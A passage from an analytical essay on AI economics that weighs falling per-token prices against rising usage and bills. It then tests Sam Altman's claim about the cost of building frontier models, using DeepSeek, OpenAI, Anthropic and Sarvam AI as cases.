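OpenAI's prices depend on how quickly a customer wants an answer, not on the time of day. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 at the standard rate, $24 for developers who can wait up to eight hours, and $80 for those who want the answer quickly. The fastest service, Ultrafast, costs $120 until the end of February 2027 and $240 after that, which is ten times the price for developers who can wait.

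Google has also scheduled a price increase. Franzen lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 and $3.75 until the end of 2026, and at double those prices from 1 January 2027.

None of this has yet reversed the fall in prices. Scarce chips raise the price of an hour of computing, but better models reduce the number of hours an answer needs, and in 2026 the second effect was much stronger. A shortage would have to make computing about 13 times more expensive within a year to cancel Epoch's average rate of decline. A shortage can still affect which customers are served first, so Altman's prediction can hold for overnight document processing but not for a programmer who wants an answer immediately.

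### Ord and Denain on paying for thought

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has raised an objection that would apply even if chips were plentiful. A developer that improves a model by training it for longer pays once and can spread the expense over every future answer, but improving a model by having it reason for longer adds an expense to every use.

If extra training costs $100 million and the model produces a billion answers, the training adds 10 cents to the cost of each. With ten billion answers, it adds only 1 cent. If the developer instead gets the same improvement by having the model write 20,000 more tokens per answer, at $40 per million tokens, every answer costs 80 cents more, however many the model produces.

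Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, has replied that this burden is short-lived, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly once a model has reached it. The roughly 390-fold fall within a year on the ARC-AGI puzzles is one example. More recently, OpenAI reported in November that its mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol outscored September's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on an evaluation called LifeVal at about a seventh of the cost.

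Denain's reply holds for a customer whose task stays the same. It applies less well to one who always needs the best available model, because that customer moves to a new, expensive level of capability as soon as the old one becomes cheap. Ord is right that long reasoning is a permanent expense for this second customer.

Altman's February 2025 essay is consistent with both falling prices and growing bills. Its first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If that factor is ten, and the cost of a given level of intelligence falls tenfold a year, a customer can move up one step a year without paying more. If the customer moves up two steps a year, the bill grows tenfold each year, even though Altman's tenfold rule holds exactly.

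### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Moving to better models is one way for a bill to grow while prices fall. Using more tokens is another, and the arithmetic is simple:

new bill = old bill × growth in tokens ÷ fall in price

A company that buys a billion tokens a month at $10 per million pays $10,000. If the price falls to $1 a year later and the company uses 30 times as many tokens, it pays $30,000 for 30 billion. Its monthly bill has tripled, even though each token costs a tenth as much.

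Altman expected something like this. In the same sentence of his essay as the tenfold rule, he wrote that lower prices "lead to much more use". This is good for OpenAI, whose revenue grows whenever usage rises faster than prices fall. Sevilla and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the company's revenue was tripling every year.

Agents are the main reason usage can grow so quickly. An agent works through a task in many steps, and at each step the model processes everything that came before. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model processes 55,000 tokens over a 10-step task (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000). Over a 100-step task it processes 5.05 million, about 92 times as many for ten times the steps.

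Without caching, reading those 5.05 million tokens costs about $50 with GPT-6 Astra and $40 with GPT-6.2 Astra. With caching, new tokens cost slightly more and repeated ones much less:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 new tokens, stored for reuse | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| 4.95 million repeated tokens | $4.95 | $1.98 |
| Total, excluding output | $6.20 | $2.98 |

The headline price fell by only 20% between the two models, but the cost of reading in this example fell by more than half, because OpenAI cut the price of cached tokens from $1 to $0.40 per million. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had priced them at $0.20 per million for Fable 5.2. Companies in late 2026 were competing partly on the price of cached tokens, which most comparisons of list prices leave out.

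### "A huge issue"

By June 2026, customers were worried about the cost of AI, Altman said at an event called Intelligence at Work. He repeated a standing joke among them: "My company spent my entire 2026 budget in Q1." Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'* reported that this was the first time OpenAI's clients had raised the matter. Altman said people had been "totally happy" with their spending at the start of the year.

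Axios reported that cost had become the second most common concern Altman heard from customers, after the wish for simpler ways to work with AI. He said he wanted customers to "never worry about it being great and affordable", but again gave no figure.

Some of the spending had little to do with need. Companies had ranked employees on internal leaderboards by how many tokens they used, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". *Sam Altman Says OpenAI’s Top Token Spender Burns 100 Billion a Month* (2026) reported that Amazon shut down its leaderboard. Uber reportedly limited token use after its chief operating officer said the spending was becoming harder to justify. Uber became an often-cited example, and the headline of Stocktwits' *What Is AI Tokenomics?* includes the phrase "Uber's AI Spending Shock".

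Ranking employees by the tokens they use is a poor way to measure even their spending. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, 100 billion tokens cost $40,000 as cached input, $800,000 as new input and $4 million as output. An employee could top the ranking by leaving an agent to reread the same files all month, at a hundredth of what the same number of output tokens would cost.

Spending on AI can grow very large when nobody limits its use, as OpenAI's staff show. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, the company reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, nearly twice the average base salary of $310,000 that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for OpenAI's employees in 2025. OpenAI pays only what it costs to serve the models, which is presumably less. An outside company whose engineers used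 as much AI would pay list prices unless it had negotiated a discount.

Companies that do ration tokens can often save more by choosing models carefully than by waiting for the next price cut. OpenAI suggests using an expensive model to plan a piece of software and a cheap one to write the routine parts. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each producing 10,000 tokens of output. With GPT-6.2 Astra at every step, the output costs $40. If GPT-6 Luna can handle 90 of the steps with the same number of tokens, the output costs $4.45, about a ninth as much, with no change in prices. But someone has to find out which 90 steps Luna can do reliably, and mistakes in that choice may cost more than the tokens saved.

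Altman expects usage to keep climbing. The Miami Herald reported that the heaviest user inside OpenAI was using a million times as many tokens as an earlier record-holder, whose monthly total was about what the average person in the world now uses. Altman projected another millionfold increase. If prices follow his rule and fall tenfold each year, they will take six years to fall a millionfold.

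## What a frontier model costs to make

Altman's $10 million remark is about the money a developer spends before it can sell any tokens. He has not said exactly which models count as frontier models or which expenses he includes, and whether the claim is true depends on both.

### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one "at or near the best available at the time" of its release. This definition doesn't specify how near the best a model must be, and a model can lead in mathematics while trailing in programming. But it is the only reading that fits Altman's statement in February 2026 that frontier models had become more expensive since 2023. Matching the best model of 2023 had become much cheaper by then, so he must have meant models at or near the best of their own time.

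Lawmakers prefer a standard they can count. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 reserves the term "frontier model" for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act doesn't use the term, but it presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula that converts such thresholds into money:

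cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per hour × share of the peak achieved) × price per chip-hour

They assume that developers achieve 15–35% of their chips' peak performance in the main part of training and pay $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 25% and $2 on Nvidia's H100 chips, reaching California's threshold costs about $225 million and reaching the EU's about $22 million. Under California's definition, then, Altman is right almost by arithmetic alone. But this doesn't show whether a clever team could build an equally good model with less computation, which is what people in India wanted to know.

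*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten that had used the most computation when it was released. This moving threshold works well for tracking costs over time, but it has the same weakness when used to test Altman's claim, because it selects models for being expensive to train.

Matching last year's best model is too easy a standard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company could match a $40 million model for $10 million a year later, but the frontier would have advanced by then. The first definition is therefore the right one for Altman's claim.

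### From one training run to the whole bill

The narrowest cost figure people cite is the chip rental for the final training run, which produces the released model. It is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run and the hourly price per chip. A slightly broader figure also includes chip rental for the later stages, in which developers train the model to handle longer texts, follow instructions and reason.

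An even broader cost figure includes experiments, failed runs and tests. Developers rarely publish what these cost, so researchers have to estimate it. Cottier and colleagues used evidence about GPT-3 and two other large models of its generation to estimate that developing a model takes, in total, 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final training run.

The broadest estimates also include staff, data and machines. To estimate staff costs, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the number of contributors by the share of their time spent on the model, their pay and the length of the project. They assumed median pay of $330,000 a year, including equity. They had no estimate for the cost of acquiring data, so their broadest figure is incomplete.

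A company that owns its chips can count either what it paid for them or the value they lose while it uses them. For the second, Cottier and colleagues use roughly this formula:

cost of the run ≈ value of the hardware at the start × 0.32 × length of the run in years

The 0.32 reflects how quickly better chips make old ones less valuable. By this method, and including electricity, GPT-4's final run cost $40 million. Buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. Both figures are correct. The first is lower because the company still has the chips when the run ends, but it has to raise the $800 million before the run can start.

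Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average, which would put GPT-4's final run at around $80 million. The hardware lost about $90 million in value over GPT-4's entire development. Hardware accounted for 47–64% of the total development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in this detail, so GPT-4 probably cost $140 million to $190 million to develop. According to CTV News, Altman said in 2023 that training OpenAI's foundation model had cost "much more" than $100 million. That is consistent with a $40 million final run if he was counting the whole project.

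### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

The best-known challenge to Altman's claim comes from DeepSeek. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of training V3, assuming H800 chips rent for $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same computing power but slower connections between chips.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
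| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek owned the chips, so the $5.576 million is a hypothetical rental bill. The choice of $2 an hour isn't crucial. Denain and Wu's range of hourly prices gives totals of $4.2 million to $8.4 million, and the price would have to exceed $3.58 to push the total above $10 million.

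DeepSeek's figure of 2.664 million GPU-hours is plausible, although *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so training V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported time, each chip had to achieve about 35% of its ordinary peak speed, or 23% of its peak at the lower numerical precision that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both are within the range that Denain and Wu consider normal. This check relies on DeepSeek's own token count, and Amodei points out that outsiders can verify a model's size but not how much text its developer trained it on.

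The main reason for the low figure is the mixture-of-experts design. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* describes the performance of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model, as comparable to V3's or worse. Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. It also uses 11 times as many parameters for each token, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so the design can account for nearly all of the difference. DeepSeek also had its chips calculate while data moved between them, and it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model after a failure.

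V3 used about a thirtieth of the computing threshold in California's definition of a frontier model, yet DeepSeek reported performance comparable to that of the leading American models GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whether that put V3 at the frontier is debatable. OpenAI had just released the full version of o1, a reasoning model, which V3 was not. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. He had reasons to play down V3, because he runs a competitor and was arguing for restrictions on chip sales to China, but GPT-4o's release in May supports his estimate.

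### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek's R1 has a stronger claim to frontier status. When it came out in January 2025, its results were comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, though OpenAI had already previewed the more capable o3. DeepSeek did not publish R1's training cost until that September, when *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature*.

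The $294,000 that headlines reported as the cost of training DeepSeek's R1 covers only the step from V3 to R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the work began with V3-Base, the model produced by V3's main training. DeepSeek first used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train a trial version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek then used 5,000 GPU-hours to create example answers and the same 512 chips for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, again at $2 each.

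R1's $294,000 comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Adding R1's cost to that of the first two stages of V3's training gives about $5.86 million, which is the figure to compare with Altman's $10 million if only the final training counts.

Other developers' figures can be misread in the same way. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a cost of $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax. That figure covers three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips and excludes the cost of training the model that MiniMax started from.

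Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek left R1's computing out of the original paper because the amount would reveal how many chips it had. Amodei, however, guessed that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap", since companies had only begun to use reinforcement learning for reasoning and small budgets still bought large gains. If DeepSeek's figures for R1's cost are correct, he was right. But he expected companies to soon spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on the reinforcement learning stage.

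### What V3 cost DeepSeek

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the $5.576 million excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a system to see how much it matters. V3's two main design features came from an earlier model, V2, with which DeepSeek had established that they worked, so part of the cost of V3 was the cost of making V2. One of these features reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and Patel and colleagues believe that a whole team took several months to develop it.

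In its last stage of training, DeepSeek trained V3 on the outputs of a reasoning model from the R1 series. That stage took only 5,000 GPU-hours, and the $10,000 given for it also excludes the cost of making the reasoning model. R1's $294,000 excludes experiments that DeepSeek ran on older chips with a smaller model before committing to the full-size one.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the total cost. Applying Cottier and colleagues' multiplier to the main training run gives $6 million to $21 million for computing, so experiments alone may not have taken the total past $10 million, but staff costs almost certainly did. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek had about 150 employees, who would have cost $10 million a year at an average of $67,000 each. Patel and colleagues had also heard of salary offers above $1.3 million.

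Buying the chips adds far more to the cost. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, in servers worth $1.6 billion. Amodei put the cost of that many chips at about $1 billion. These figures imply $20,000 to $32,000 per chip, so the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost roughly $41 million to $66 million. V3's training used them for only 57 days.

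| What the figure covers | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training at rental prices | $5.6 million | about $80 million |
| Final training on owned chips | $2 million to $3 million | $40 million |
| All computing for development | $6 million to $21 million (rented) | $90 million (owned) |
| Computing and staff | unknown, but very probably over $10 million | $140 million to $190 million |
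| Buying the chips for the final run | $41 million to $66 million | $800 million |

The $1.6 billion is no better a measure of V3's cost than the $5.576 million, because High-Flyer also used the servers for trading, and DeepSeek used them to serve customers and develop other models. Many comparisons in early 2025 made DeepSeek look hundreds of times more efficient than American companies by comparing its rental bill for one run with their total spending. Amodei made a fairer comparison when he said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train", which is perhaps five or ten times as much as V3, for a model that Anthropic had trained most of a year earlier.

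DeepSeek therefore refutes the version of Altman's claim that counts only the final training, provided that R1 was close enough to the best models of January 2025. It doesn't refute the version that counts everything a company must pay for, which is the natural meaning of building a model with a $10 million budget. A team that started with $10 million in 2023 could have paid for V3's final run, but not for the earlier work DeepSeek needed to learn how to do it.

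### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for developing GPT-3, a frontier model when OpenAI introduced it in 2020, lost about $4 million in value. If hardware made up 47–64% of the total cost, as in their sample, GPT-3 cost $6 million to $9 million to develop, including staff. GPT-4, which followed three years later, cost about 20 times as much.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) across 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. If that trend continued from GPT-4, a run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

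*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year, more slowly than the 2.4-fold rate Cottier and colleagues found for training costs. It attributes the difference partly to rising staff costs, but the 2.4-fold rate covers only hardware and energy. Its other explanation is enough to account for the difference, because training runs were getting 1.4 times longer each year and each model therefore used up more of the machine's life.

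The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while AI chips' performance per dollar has recently grown about 1.5-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 3.3, close to Epoch's figure. The difference from Cottier and colleagues' 2.4-fold estimate doesn't necessarily mean that cost growth accelerated, because their sample goes back further and includes models for games and images. At 3.5-fold a year, frontier training became about 28 times as expensive between Altman's original remark in June 2023 and his return to the subject in February 2026.

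Amodei explains why better methods haven't brought the total down. If a discovery halves the cost of training a given model, the developer usually still spends the full budget and gets a better model. The cost of reaching an existing level of performance falls, as it does for answers, but competition keeps the budget for the next model growing.

Estimates for individual models after GPT-4 are rougher. For GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $400 million for the final training run, and the lowest values give $130 million.

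On a rental basis, the cost rose from roughly $80 million for GPT-4 to $400 million in just under two years, or 2.3-fold a year. Comparing the $400 million with GPT-4's $40 million instead gives a tenfold increase, or 3.3-fold a year, but the $40 million is the loss in value of owned hardware. Mixing the two accounting methods can therefore make growth at the older rate look close to the newer one.

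Costs don't rise with every release, either. OpenAI had typically used about 100 times more computation for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Other developers kept using more. Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its research. By Denain and Wu's formula, renting the chips for that run would cost at least $600 million.

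### Most research computing goes to experiments

Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on research. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 computing costs from press reports about documents the company had shown investors. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing, which OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years and doubled the research figure, which brought training and research to $5 billion. It then estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total.

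Denain and Wu later compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Research computing in a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

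The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI's share is uncertain because the documents included forecasts for the end of the year and Epoch guessed how to spread the research costs. Without the doubling, OpenAI's share rises only to about 12%. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the research spending still includes them.

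Companies behind the leaders presumably need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works. MiniMax's figures fit this and Z.ai's don't, but three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax and Z.ai both spent far more than $10 million a year on research computing without overtaking OpenAI.

OpenAI's research spending was about ten times the cost of its final runs, well above the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues assumed for a single model. The two estimates needn't conflict, because OpenAI's total includes work on future models and ideas that led nowhere, and there is no correct way to charge these to one product. Sevilla and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-5, which benefited from OpenAI's work on o1 and o3, so one could count all, some or none of that work. Their $5 billion figure covers all research in the four months before the launch, and they called the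 calculation illustrative.

### Anthropic's $10 billion quarter

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent a total of almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. At the 2026 rate, it spends $10 million in a little over two hours. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

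Only part of this money goes toward making models, because it also pays for answering customers' questions, which is called inference. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, the latest year with a breakdown. That split of about 60 to 40 is based on press reports of the company's own projections. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after using nearly three-quarters of it for research in 2024. Inference takes a growing share as a company gains customers, even while its research budget rises. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

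If research took 50–60% of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026, it came to $5 billion or $6 billion. If final runs made up 10–23% of that, as they did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, Anthropic spent between $500 million and $1.4 billion on them that quarter. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, because the shares come from earlier years and mostly from other companies. But even the low estimate would have to be more than 50 times too high for the final runs to have cost under $10 million.

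## What $10 million can build

The sums that OpenAI and Anthropic spend don't prove that everyone else has to spend as much. Altman made his $10 million claim as a remark, without an argument, but it seems to need three premises:

1. A frontier model has to match the best general-purpose models of its time.
2. Matching them takes far more than $10 million of computing and research.
3. A developer can't escape that cost by copying a stronger model, adapting someone else's or building something narrower.

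It is fair to define a frontier model as one that matches the best models of its time, though a model that falls short of this can still be useful to hundreds of millions of people. The premises about cost and shortcuts are empirical claims, and either could be false.

### Five million GPU-hours

At $2 per GPU-hour, $10 million rents 5 million hours, enough to run about 2,300 chips for 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's ordinary peak, the total is

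5,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

This figure is generous. At the prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu consider normal, the same money buys between 2 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The figure also assumes the team spends nothing on salaries, data or experiments.

The table compares this budget with DeepSeek V3 and with five models for which Epoch AI has estimated the training computation.

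| Model | Released | Operations | Multiple of the $10 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 21 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 64 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 70 |

Some of these estimates are very rough. Epoch AI inferred GPT-4.5's training compute from its benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known figures. The chips and training time behind the $400 million cost estimate for GPT-4.5 would imply nearly 3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than four times the benchmark-based estimate. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a range starting at 5 × 10²⁵, but even the low end is seven times what $10 million buys.

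Training compute for the leading models of 2026 has to be extrapolated. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest in February 2026 used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, or 180 times what the $10 million budget covers.

The right test is the smallest run that reaches the frontier, not the largest run, because a developer may spend more than it needs to. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. In January 2025, the smallest such run may have been the training of DeepSeek's R1. If so, and if only final training counts, the premise about cost was false at that time.

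The claim is much harder to refute once the budget has to cover research. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has explained that developers run many experiments to be sure of their methods before starting a long and expensive training run. Final runs took 10–23% of research computing at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. At those shares, a $10 million computing budget leaves $1 million to $2.3 million for the final run, enough to buy 3–8% of the computation that went into GPT-4. A team that copies published methods can spend a larger share on the final run, but it still has to pay its engineers. Cottier and colleagues assumed $330,000 a year per engineer, so ten engineers would use up a third of the money in a year.

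### How long until $10 million is enough

The answer changes if the goal is to match a particular model and not the current frontier. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train, and the cost of training an equally good one falls *k*-fold a year. It reaches $10 million after

years = ln 10 ÷ ln *k*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a $400 million model, the 10 becomes 40. That is a reasonable figure for a recent frontier model, since Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive run to date at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's.

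| Yearly fall in training cost | Wait for a $100 million model | Wait for a $400 million model |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 16 months |
| 44-fold | 7 months | 12 months |
| 200-fold | 5 months | 8 months |

The threefold rate comes from research on models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The 16-fold and 44-fold rates come from an analysis of newer models on the forum LessWrong. Its author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each score of 5, 10, 15 and so on, the author tracked the least computation any model had needed to reach it, and fitted a trend to these record lows.

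The median trend was a 16-fold fall a year. A weighted average, using weights the author chose by judgement, gave 57-fold. A critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had used unusually large amounts of computation for their ability, which would make later models look too efficient. When the author repeated the calculation without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44.

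Neither number is precise. The trends for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some were based on only two models. As in the price studies, a single estimate that is too low can set the trend, and developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks. The author's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lay between 2-fold and 200-fold, so the table includes both ends of that range.

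A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba avoids some of these problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training computation, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model, though smaller, writes so many more tokens that its answers cost more, which offsets part of the saving in training.

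These rates also measure computation for the final training run, mostly in pretraining, so they don't show that the cost of the research and salaries behind a model falls by a factor of 16 each year.

Even if the cost of matching a given model kept falling 16-fold a year, a company with $10 million would fall further behind the frontier, though it could match better models over time. If each year's frontier model costs 3.5 times as much as the last, as Epoch AI estimates, the company would wait about five months longer to match each year's model than the previous year's.

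### Learning from a stronger model

DeepSeek's low costs are the usual counterexample to Altman's claim. One reply is that Chinese developers save money through distillation, letting American companies pay for the hardest part.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies officially accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

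It is less clear how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither said how much money distillation saved.

At $40 per million output tokens, $10 million buys 250 billion tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra. That is less than 2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3, so a small company can't use distillation to replace its whole training set with a flagship's answers. It could afford 14.8 trillion tokens from GPT-6 Luna, at 50 cents per million, but Luna is a weaker model. Distillation is much more practical in the last stages of training, which need far less text. A billion tokens from the flagship cost only $40,000, though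 providers often hide the intermediate reasoning that a competitor would most like to copy.

If the US accusations are correct, they both support and weaken Altman's claim. Distillation requires an expensive model that somebody has already built, so it can't advance the frontier by itself, but it spares a follower the expense of building that model. Altman's claim holds if "building a frontier model" means getting there independently, but it is harder to defend if a close copy a few months later also counts.

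### Starting from open weights

Adapting an open-weight model costs even less, because the developer starts with a finished model and trains it further on new material. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how this works for Indian languages. Natural text is scarce in many of them, so the Nemotron team used Google's open model Gemma 4 31B to translate selected English documents. This produced about 2.5 trillion tokens in twelve priority languages, including 225 billion in the Latin alphabet, which many Indians use for messages. Another ten languages got 327 billion tokens in total. The team then trained Nemotron 3.5 Super further on a mixture of translated and natural text.

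The computing for such a project can be very cheap. Training a model with 10 billion active parameters on a trillion additional tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations, which cost about $83,000 at the prices and speeds assumed above. For a model with as many active parameters as DeepSeek V3, the same training costs about $310,000. Producing the translations and checking the result cost extra, but $10 million is more than enough for all of this work.

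Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, has tried both adapting a model and building from scratch. It first adapted Mistral Small, a French open-weight model, to make Sarvam M, and later trained two models from scratch. In *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), Artificial Analysis gives Sarvam M a score of 8 on its index and Sarvam 105B, the larger of the two later models, a score of 18. The newer Mistral Small 4 scores 27, so Sarvam would probably have done better on general ability by adapting that.

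Sarvam had other reasons to train its own model from scratch. A company that adapts an existing model has less control over what went into it and depends on someone else to release the next one. It also inherits the model's weaknesses. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and training one further in Hindi doesn't improve its mathematics.

So the premise that no shortcut works is too strong. For well under $10 million, a developer can get a model that would have been at the frontier not long ago, but can't get today's best model for that amount unless its owner releases the weights.

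### A test of reading documents

Altman can most easily answer objections based on models built for one task, since he has praised India's specialised models himself. The best example from the New Delhi summit was Sarvam Vision, which reads documents in Indian languages, including handwriting and pages that mix scripts. It scored 84.3% on the olmOCR document-reading test, above Google's Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman’s viral ‘awkward’ moment hid the real shock* (2026).

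Sarvam Vision and the company's 105-billion-parameter model are different models, but the article treats them as one and concludes that an Indian startup can outperform Gemini 3 on a fraction of the budget. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) lists Vision separately, as a product for understanding documents, and Artificial Analysis notes that the 105-billion-parameter model accepts only text. Sarvam beat much larger companies at reading scanned pages, which is valuable in a country with so many scripts and so much paper, but this doesn't show that it could match them at programming or science.

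### Sarvam's models from scratch

Sarvam's general-purpose models are a better test of Altman's claim. The company presented Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B at the summit Altman attended, and later released the weights. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained both from scratch in India, the smaller on 16 trillion tokens and the larger on 12 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models. For each token, the smaller uses 2.4 billion of its parameters and the larger about 10 billion.

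The main training took about 7 × 10²³ operations for the larger model and 2 × 10²³ for the smaller one, assuming six operations per active parameter for each token. Renting the chips for both would cost about $1.3 million under the assumptions used for the $10 million budget.

The actual computing bill was about 20 times as high. The personal site veda.ng, citing press reports, puts it at ₹246.71 crore (₹2.467 billion, or about $28 million at ₹88 to the dollar) for 4,096 H100 chips over six months. That is roughly ₹138 for each of 18 million GPU-hours, within the range of the lowest bids the government received for H100s in 2025, ₹134 to ₹153 an hour.

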